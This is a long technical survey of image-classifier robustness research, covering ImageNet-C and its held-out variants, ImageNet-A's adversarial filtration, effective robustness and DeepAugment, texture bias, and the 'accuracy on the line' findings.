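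Re-estimating ResNet-50's batch normalization statistics on corrupted test images lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 71.4 with one image, 65.0 with eight and 62.2 with all of them. The last figure is better than AugMix's 65.3, even though the network's learned weights did not change. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar effect, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 48.7%. Much of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-C therefore came from badly scaled features, while the information the network needed was still in the images.

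ImageNet-C normally scores each image on its own, but with adaptation the network receives a batch of images that all have the same corruption at the same severity. Schneider and colleagues argued that this is often realistic. For example, a medical scanner produces the same artefacts all day, and a car in a sandstorm stays in it for a while. Schneider and colleagues proposed reporting scores with and without adaptation.

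Adaptation is useful when a system's environment is new but steady, and much less useful when the type of shift changes from image to image. In their control experiment, which shuffled the corruptions and severities together, recomputing the statistics barely changed the error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A's unaltered photographs, the error stayed above 99%.

### A distance between augmentations and corruptions

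Mintun and colleagues wanted to measure resemblance instead of judging it by eye. They took a network trained with only standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer to turn each image into a list of numbers, $\hat{f}(x)$. They then described any alteration $t$, whether augmentation or corruption, by the average change it causes in those numbers:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

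Two alterations are similar if they push the network's features in similar directions by similar amounts, even when their programs have nothing in common.

An augmentation method produces a huge range of alterations, so the next question is which of them to compare with a corruption. Averaging them gives misleading results. In one experiment, training images received either impulse noise or motion blur, and Mintun and colleagues varied the proportions. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A few similar examples were enough, however different the rest were. Their measure, the minimal sample distance, therefore uses the closest alteration in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$ from the augmentation method:

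$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \right\|$$

The expectation averages over random versions of the corruption, such as different patterns of noise.

They tested the measure with nine of the operations used in AugMix. Each of the 512 possible subsets served as an augmentation scheme, and they trained a CIFAR-10 network with each. Networks trained with schemes closer to a corruption usually had lower error on it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but only about 0.3 for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Solarizing, which adds bright pixels, brought schemes closer to impulse noise but had little effect on their distance from motion blur. Sideways shifts brought schemes closer to motion blur but had little effect on their distance from impulse noise.

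In a further experiment, training with roughly 100 fixed alterations, picked for their closeness to the test corruptions, gave slightly better results on CIFAR-10-C than full AugMix training, which would generate about five million different ones. Most of AugMix's variety was unnecessary for doing well on this test, although it might help on a different one.

### ImageNet-C̄ and how much of the gains survived

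To find out, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), a set of corruptions unlike the original 15. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online. They then sampled 100,000 possible sets of ten and kept only those on which a standard network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the most destructive corruptions. They ranked the corruptions by how much each added to a set's distance from ImageNet-C, and kept the top ten. These include checkerboards of hidden squares, concentric waves, sparkles and the rippling distortion of light through water. They fixed the procedure before looking at how any robustness methods performed.

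The table below gives ResNet-50's plain error rates. Patch Gaussian adds noise to one square of each image, and Stylized ImageNet adds photographs repainted in other styles. The last column compares each method's improvement over standard training on the two test sets.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
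| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every method lost part of its gain on the new corruptions, but some lost far more than others. Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C but are more than four points apart on the new corruptions. Someone choosing between them for a safety-critical system could not have predicted this gap from their ImageNet-C results.

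Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. They found no consistent drop on ImageNet-C̄, and three of the five did better on it than on ImageNet-C, so the new set is not simply harder.

Defenders of these methods can argue that partial transfer is still robustness. No method should be expected to help equally with every type of corruption, and Mintun and colleagues deliberately chose corruptions far from the original 15. Corruptions in ordinary camera use might be closer to those 15. On these figures, the argument is fairly strong for AugMix and DeepAugment, which kept more than half of their gains, but weak for Patch Gaussian.

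The averages make the methods look somewhat better than they are, though. Much of the remaining improvement comes from one corruption, blue-noise sampling, which Mintun and colleagues describe as conceptually similar to impulse noise. They suspected that their distance measure had failed there. Without it, AugMix's gain on the new set falls from 5.3 points to about 3, a third of its gain on ImageNet-C. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix keeps about 6.7 points of its 17.1-point gain on ImageNet-C, and Patch Gaussian keeps almost none of its gain. Even the strongest combination reduces error unevenly, by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by almost nothing on either kind of sparkle.

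Overfitting inflated the gains on ImageNet-C, but the methods also made some general progress. Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions are then a very small test set, and researchers had been choosing methods by their scores on it. The benchmark's four extra corruptions are too similar to the other 15 to solve this, so Mintun and colleagues wanted researchers to hold back a set of dissimilar ones.

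### Held-out corruptions and web-scale training

Holding out corruptions for testing works only if the training data do not already contain them. Researchers can check this reasonably well when they train on clean ImageNet photographs with a known list of augmentations, but it is much harder with billions of web images, which already include similar damage. If a tiny share of similar examples is enough, as in the impulse noise experiment, a web collection probably covers most of ImageNet-C.

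Schneider and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Recomputing normalization lowered mCE by 9.9 points for a large network trained on ImageNet. A network of the same design, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, already had an mCE of 51.7, and recomputing normalization lowered it by only 0.1 points. Training on the Instagram images seems to have helped the network keep its features on the right scale under these corruptions.

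A model that handles blur because it trained on many blurred images is still useful to someone deploying a vision system. But its good score is weak evidence of how it will handle conditions nobody foresaw, and testing that was the main reason to hold corruptions out of training.

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C's six artificial distortions to restore that kind of test. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from the LAION web images, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from them. They also took models' lower scores on LAION-C as a sign that it was less familiar. This is weaker evidence, because a distortion can also lower scores by hiding the object. At the highest level, the pasted patches cover about 92% of the object, and even a model trained on LAION-C's distortions got only 14% of those images right.

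The best model scored 67.5% on LAION-C, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles both images and text, scored 54.1%, and people averaged 47.0%. Li and colleagues also compared how ImageNet-C and LAION-C ranked 40 models that did fairly well on ImageNet-C. The rank correlation was 0.66, which means the two benchmarks put roughly five out of six pairs of models in the same order. ImageNet-C scores therefore partly predict performance on stranger distortions, but not well enough to replace testing on them.

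Some of the high scores may come from shortcuts. Li and colleagues think certain models identify a heavily covered object from the background that remains visible. That counts as robustness on the benchmark, but the shortcut would fail for an object in an unusual place.

ImageNet-3DCC's corruptions are more realistic than ImageNet-C's, but realism alone does not make them unfamiliar to a web-trained model. Several recent tests extend ImageNet-C's approach to models that answer questions about images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces BENCH-C, a compact test that measures changes in a model's output distribution as well as in its answers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) questions whether stronger distortion always makes a task harder for such models, and reports that model size alone does not determine robustness. *Latent Denoising Improves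 Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) sets out a fixed procedure for testing models on many image-and-text benchmarks with ImageNet-C-style corruptions.

A fixed procedure makes results comparable, but developers can tune their methods to it, as they could with ImageNet-C. When a company keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot check which distortions its model was trained on.

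## ImageNet-A and the collection of naturally hard images

Another way to test a classifier on unfamiliar images is to collect ordinary photographs that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues used this method, called adversarial filtration, to find the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, the test set from *Natural Adversarial Examples*. Researchers had already used adversarial filtration on language tests, mostly to remove the easiest examples. Hendrycks and colleagues also removed those of middling difficulty, keeping only the hardest.

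### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

They first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion among them would be a bad mistake. Confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier says little about a classifier, but confusing a Persian cat with a candle is hard to excuse. They then built the set in four steps:

1. Download photographs whose user-supplied labels or tags match a class, from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife.
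2. Run two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. Delete the photograph if a network gets any crop right or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Keep at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx.
4. Select by hand clear photographs that show only one of the classes.

ImageNet-A's dragonfly class began with 81,413 photographs downloaded from iNaturalist. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 of them, and the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452. Graduate students selected 80 of these by hand, and could have picked hundreds more with more time. They did this work over several months, and memorized the class list so that they would notice a second object in a picture.

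About 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the filter, and about one in a thousand reached the final set. ImageNet-A therefore shows that classifiers can fail on ordinary photographs, but its scores do not indicate how often a deployed system would encounter such photographs.

### Mistakes that classifiers share

Ordinary classifiers usually label at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from these 200 classes correctly. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at about 90%, but this figure was for their own graduate students, so other people might do worse.

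The filter guaranteed failure only for the two ResNet-50 networks, but other networks also did badly. AlexNet scored 1.8%, VGG-19 2.1% and a ResNet-50 trained from scratch 2.2%. Networks trained on ImageNet evidently share many weaknesses. This matters for safety because an engineer might add a second classifier to catch the first one's mistakes, and on these photographs DenseNet-121 would have caught very few.

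Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several kinds of failure. Some networks overgeneralised visual patterns, for example by labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. Some relied too much on colour and texture. Others seemed to identify objects by their usual surroundings, associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. The labels given to different pictures of a swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Hendrycks and colleagues based these descriptions on examples and did not count how often each failure occurred.

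They then tested several ways to improve the score:

| Network and training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, about ten times more labelled images | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image onto another. Res2Net changes the building blocks of a ResNet, and DeiT is a vision transformer, which, unlike the other networks, uses no convolutions. AugMix had considerably reduced errors on ImageNet-C, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by less than two points. Accuracy on a fifth of ImageNet-A stayed below 2% even after training on the other four fifths. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were the most promising way to improve robustness.

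### What the filter does to the score

Let $g$ be the model used for filtering and $f$ the model under test. Ignoring the extra steps, the score on a filtered set is

$$\mathbb{P}\left(f(x) = y \mid g(x) \neq y\right)$$

which is the chance that $f$ is right about an image that $g$ gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers each get 90% of a large pool of photographs right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will still score 90% on the photographs that the first gets wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, it will score zero. The score therefore depends on how much a model's errors overlap with the filter's, as well as on how good the model is.

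Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found this effect in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which tested 204 ImageNet models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered against a model, the initial drop in accuracy was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. The sharp change on ImageNet-A at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to filter it, weakens the conclusion about architecture, since almost any better network would be likely to show a large gain.

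SWAG, an earlier filtered test of common-sense reasoning in language, had a similar history. When it was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues took both cases as evidence that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models available at the time.

The handicap is easier to see when the filter model is strong. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected images from existing test sets that one version of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on web images and text, had misclassified under many different framings. That version of CLIP scored 1.9% on the resulting benchmark, while AlexNet, a far weaker classifier, scored 7.3%. A slightly different CLIP that takes larger images scored 2.0%, so the handicap extended to a closely related model. These scores therefore don't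 show that AlexNet is more robust than CLIP.

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to object detectors, which locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. EfficientDet-D7, the model used to filter the images, lost 74.5% of its usual score, while Faster RCNN, an older detector, lost 36.3%. Lau and colleagues inferred that newer detectors were no more robust. Selection explains part of this result, since EfficientDet-D7 also scored below a smaller model from its own family that it normally beats. But two unrelated detectors lost about 70%, so many of the images must have been hard for other reasons.

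The most systematic test of the method used language tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets with each of 18 models. Stronger filter models generally made the tests harder for all models, and models did especially badly on tests filtered with their own base model. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. On one task, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered scores were so close together that a few examples could change the order. Phang and colleagues also found signs that existing datasets such as Adversarial NLI, for which people write examples to fool a model, put that model at a disadvantage.

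The filtered language tests also contained too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. Filtering with a good model predictably causes this. Suppose 1% of the labels in a collection are wrong and the filter keeps all of those examples. If the filter model fails on 30% of the correctly labelled examples, wrong labels make up about 3% of the final test. If it fails on only 2% of them, wrong labels make up about a third. ImageNet-Hard fits this pattern. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the labels in the final set were unreliable, even after having people check doubtful images and removing 2,280 of them.

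### Background, framing and wrong labels

Wrong labels seem to be a much smaller problem in ImageNet-A. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the labelled object in every photograph. The researchers removed 127 photographs (1.7%) that showed objects from several classes or nothing the volunteers could recognize as the labelled object. One "ambulance" photograph contained no ambulance, and another showed both a pug and a Rottweiler. By comparison, *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that roughly 20% of 20,000 re-annotated photographs from ImageNet's ordinary validation set have more than one valid label. The two checks used different standards, but bad labels clearly cannot account for a drop of almost 90 points.

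Background explains more of the difficulty. Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small and in cluttered or unusual places, such as a stingray lying on a shore. When they cropped each photograph to the object and enlarged it, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from zero to 25.2%. The best classifier they tested, a version of EfficientNet-B7, rose from 44.7% to 59.6%. Some increase was likely for ResNet-50 because the filter had forced its score to zero, but this accounts for little of the gain, since a freshly trained ResNet-50 gets only about 2% of the full photographs right. When they cropped the photographs but kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 scored 16.9%, which suggests that removing the background mattered more than enlarging the object.

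Taesiri and colleagues found that much of this gain does not require knowing where the object is. Enlarging each photograph and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the middle. They worried that a model could improve on the benchmark by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognizing unusual objects.

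Taesiri and colleagues also tried 324 combinations of zoom and position, and counted a photograph as solved if any of them gave the right answer. CLIP's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 98.5%, and ResNet-50 reached 66.7%. But random guessing among 200 classes would solve about 80% of photographs in 324 tries. With the 36 most useful combinations, random guessing would solve about 17%, while ResNet-50 solved 55.7% and CLIP 97.2%. This is better evidence that framing matters, although the researchers chose those 36 by looking at which ones worked.

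Whether these findings count against ImageNet-A depends on how a system will use the classifier. Li and colleagues pointed out that many vision systems have a separate component that finds objects first, so their classifiers do not need to handle large backgrounds. But if a classifier receives whole photographs, missing a small animal is a real fault.

Some of the difficulty also remained after cropping. Li and colleagues made a second set of 3,286 cropped photographs that ResNet-50 still got wrong, and tested two trained people on 600 of them. The two people got 79.5% and 76.7% right, while the best classifier got 49.6% of the full set right. Two people are a small sample, especially since two others had failed the qualifying test, but the gap is large.

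### How quickly the scores rose

Some classifiers overtook the early results within about a year:

| Year | Model | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| 2020 | EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | ImageNet | 44.7% |
| 2020 | EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | ImageNet and 300 million other images | 83.7% |
| 2021 | Object detector using EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 54.0% |
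| 2023 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Web images and text | 71.3% |

The years show when researchers reported the scores. AdvProp is a form of adversarial training, and Noisy Student trains a network on images that an earlier network has labelled. The 2021 detector had the best score that Li and colleagues knew of for a system trained only on ImageNet. CLIP scored lower than the 2020 record, but it was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

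The 2020 record was already within about six points of estimated human accuracy. When Hendrycks and colleagues revised their paper in 2021, they still described performance as far from the ceiling, but they had tested networks trained on ImageNet or other public labelled datasets. Models trained on hundreds of millions of images had already closed much of the gap. Li and colleagues warned that these larger training collections may come from the same kinds of websites as ImageNet-A, so a high score might partly reflect familiar pictures. By 2023, Taesiri and colleagues judged that ImageNet-A no longer challenged models like CLIP when its images were ideally framed.

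### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers still build tests from the mistakes of current models. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has 2,500 expert-level questions and excludes any that a leading model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the low first scores to this filter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) applies a milder filter to questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

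Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote new questions and gave each one four times to five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. They then grouped the questions into families of four, each with one original and three close variants, for a total of 544.

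The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, the average for these five fell to 86%. The best model scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some fall is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time with unrelated errors will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But a person who delegates a routine task many times needs that kind of consistency, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether a model has it.

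The filter also affects this result. A question qualified if a model failed it even once in four tries, which favoured questions that models answer inconsistently, so the 86% would probably be higher on a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbolic tasks.

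## What makes classifiers robust to real-world shifts

ImageNet-C's corruptions are synthetic, applied by a program to existing photographs. A deployed classifier also encounters natural shifts, such as pictures from another country, objects seen from odd angles, or drawings when its training set had only photographs. In 2020 two groups based mainly at UC Berkeley disagreed about whether methods that reduce errors on synthetic corruptions also help with natural shifts. If these methods don't help, a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle unaltered pictures.

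### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the 204 models from their ImageNet-A analysis to look for training methods that help with natural shifts. Two of their main test sets were ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Researchers built ImageNetV2 by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure years later. Most ImageNet models score about 12 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although people do about equally well on both. ObjectNet, which shares 113 classes with ImageNet, shows everyday objects rotated, against varied backgrounds and from unusual viewpoints.

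A model's score on these sets depends heavily on its ordinary accuracy. Among 78 standard models with no special robustness training, a linear fit on ImageNet accuracy accounted for nearly all of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy and about 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy. A method that raises ImageNetV2 accuracy may therefore improve the classifier in general without giving it any special ability to handle the shift.

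Taori and colleagues proposed measuring only the part of the score that ordinary accuracy does not predict. They called this effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the ordinary test set, $\text{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta$ is the line fitted to the standard models.

Suppose the line predicts 62% accuracy under some shift for a model that scores 75% on ordinary photographs, and 68% for a model that scores 80%. Model A scores 75% on ordinary photographs and 66% under the shift, so its effective robustness is 4 points. Model B scores 80% and 68%, so its effective robustness is zero. Researchers would want to know what was unusual about model A's training, but someone who needs a classifier for the shifted photographs should still choose model B.

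For this reason Taori and colleagues also reported relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is added to a particular model. A method can do well on one measure and badly on the other. One of their tests scored classifiers by their worst answer among neighbouring video frames. On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their accuracy fell little between frames partly because it was lower to begin with.

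Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on shifted data with that of other models with the same clean accuracy. It therefore also avoids the need to choose between measuring the drop in percentage points and measuring it as a share of clean accuracy, a choice that complicated the ImageNet-C results.

### Results for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet

By this measure, most robustness methods gave almost no benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Among non-standard models, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was −0.05. Some individual corruptions predicted ImageNetV2 results better, with a correlation of 0.56 for one version of the brightness test. Yet a ResNet-50 trained with brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2,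 so the correlation did not lead to a usable training method.

Training on more data helped most, but unevenly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points higher on ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, and several trained on a billion Instagram images scored about 1.5 points higher than predicted. Another, trained on 300 million images from a private Google collection, scored 0.2 points lower than predicted. The gains did not seem to come from the quantity of data. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, as small as one thirty-second, accuracy fell, but the relationship between accuracy on the two test sets stayed the same.

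Any correlation would have been hard to detect on ImageNetV2, however, because nearly every model was within a point or two of the line, which left little variation for a corruption score to predict. Part of the accuracy drop may also have come from the way researchers selected the photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo et al., 2020) cites an estimate that correcting for statistical bias in that selection reduces the drop from 11–14 points to 3.6.

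### DeepAugment and four new test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues were answering an early version of the Taori paper, which had appeared in late 2019. They argued that researchers had tested too few kinds of natural shift, and that existing test sets changed several things at once in unknown ways. They collected four new ones:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The people who built ImageNet had told annotators to leave such pictures out.
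- StreetView StoreFronts has shop fronts from Google's street photographs, sorted into 20 types of business. The training pictures come from North America in 2019 and one camera system. Each test set changes only the country, the year or the camera.
- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing, with test sets that change the item's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, for comparison with ImageNet-C's simulated blur.

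Hendrycks and colleagues also introduced DeepAugment, which creates distorted training images by passing photographs through a damaged neural network. They used two networks that normally output an image similar to the input, one built to compress images and the other to increase their resolution. For each photograph, the program damages a network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero, reversing their signs or scrambling the signals between layers. The object in the resulting image is usually still recognizable. The classifier then trains on both the distorted images and the originals. A later variant used small, untrained networks with random weights and worked equally well on ImageNet-R.

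The table shows ResNet-50's error rates. The clean photographs are ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Style transfer redraws training photographs in the styles of various artworks.

| Training | Clean photographs | ImageNet-R | Real Blurry Images | Storefronts in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 58.7% | 56.7% |
| About ten times more labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% | 54.8% | |
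| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 56.7% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 51.7% | |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points, while the error on clean photographs stayed the same. Better ordinary accuracy cannot explain that improvement, so this is a clear case of a synthetic training method helping with a natural shift.

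On storefronts, by contrast, the error roughly doubled from familiar images to French ones whatever the augmentation. With standard training it rose from 27.2% to 56.7%, and DeepAugment did slightly worse. A change of year or camera added less than two points to the error. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that French shops have noticeably different architecture and design, and that distorting images of American storefronts probably won't produce a French one. On DeepFashion Remixed, too, no method improved results much beyond what its better performance on familiar images would predict.

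Methods that helped with ImageNet-C's simulated blur also helped with real blur, which Hendrycks and colleagues called a validation of the benchmark. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the gains were much smaller on real blur. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs from 65% to 45%, and on real blurry photographs from 58.7% to 51.7%. Only about a third of the improvement carried over, even though the benchmark imitates this corruption directly.

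### Texture bias

Hendrycks and colleagues explained their ImageNet-R results with the texture bias hypothesis, which Robert Geirhos and others had proposed. Under this hypothesis, image classifiers identify objects mainly by surface patterns such as fur or scales, whereas people rely mainly on shape. A line drawing of a dog has a dog's outline but no fur, so a classifier that depends on fur will probably fail to recognize it. Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all disturb the textures in training photographs, which makes texture a less reliable clue and should push the network to use shape more.

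Researchers measure texture bias with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. They calculate the share of a model's correct answers that name the shape instead of the texture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) report in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that this share averages 96% for people, while most classifiers strongly favour texture.

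The hypothesis fits the results for renditions and storefronts fairly well, but it does not fully explain robustness in general. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Models that relied more on shape did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and only models that relied strongly on texture made significant gains on ImageNet-A. No single bias they measured, including this one, could explain generalization. Earlier studies had often compared networks with different architectures, and some of the correlations they reported disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper kept the architecture fixed.

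### Which claims survived

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their own tests and largely confirmed the new result. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. In their July 2020 abstract, Taori and colleagues had reported "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts. By September they had changed this to "often little to no transfer".

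Hendrycks and colleagues disproved the general claim that synthetic methods cannot help with natural shifts. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that improvement on corruptions does not guarantee improvement elsewhere, which Taori and colleagues had shown and the results on French storefronts supported. Even on ImageNet-R, the correlation between performance and corruption robustness was only 0.35 across all non-standard models. It was 0.76 among models whose robustness methods used neither adversarial training nor extra data, so for that group an ImageNet-C score was a useful guide to performance on renditions.

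The two groups also interpreted extra data differently. Ten times more labelled ImageNet pictures hardly improved ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, but training a larger network on a billion Instagram pictures cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Using DeepAugment and AugMix instead cut the same network's error only to 47.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not treat the Instagram result as evidence for more data, because people post a lot of art on Instagram and the network might already have seen many renditions. Taori and colleagues mentioned the same problem and asked the network's developers how many renditions the data contained.

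### Accuracy on the line

Linear trends like the one Taori and colleagues used as a baseline turned out to be common. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy under various shifts. They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the ends of the range, so going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%. The table shows how much of the variation between models a straight line explained.

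| Training data | Shifted test data | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of similar images | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with simulated fog | 99.0% |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 98.4% |
| Rendered household objects | The same objects with new lighting and texture | 97.5% |

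On CIFAR-10, even old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as modern neural networks when accuracy under the shift was plotted against accuracy on ordinary data. Training for longer, changing a network's size or using more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it. In these cases, the most dependable way to improve accuracy under the shift was to improve accuracy on ordinary data.

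Miller and colleagues gave a simple mathematical model in which such a line appears. It has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The inputs are points in a space of $d$ dimensions, clustered around a centre $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with spread $\sigma$. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

where $\Delta$ is a random direction and the other symbols are fixed numbers ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with the fitted line above). For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of $\Delta$, the two accuracies then satisfy

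$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function. The possible error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so $\Delta$ hardly affects any of the classifiers. What remains is the change in distance between the clusters and in their spread, and this affects every classifier in the same way. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy falls to about 88% and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

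The model also suggests that the line should fail when noise changes the shape of the clusters as well as their size. Consistent with this, a line explained only 44% of the variation between classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise. The figure rose to 93% when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same statistical structure as the images. The line also fails if an attacker chooses $\Delta$ after seeing the classifiers, and a classifier can rise above the line if its training data contained information about $\Delta$.

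Some realistic datasets also lacked a single linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. On tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife photographs.

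The trend can even reverse: Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can make more accurate models do worse under a shift. One plausible reason is that a model can memorize wrong labels using irrelevant details, which mislead it when they change. Shortcuts can have the same effect, because the model relies on them instead of clues that are harder to learn but more dependable. Sanyal and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers on shifted data under such conditions. Carefully cleaned research datasets may therefore make the trend look more dependable than it is with messier data.

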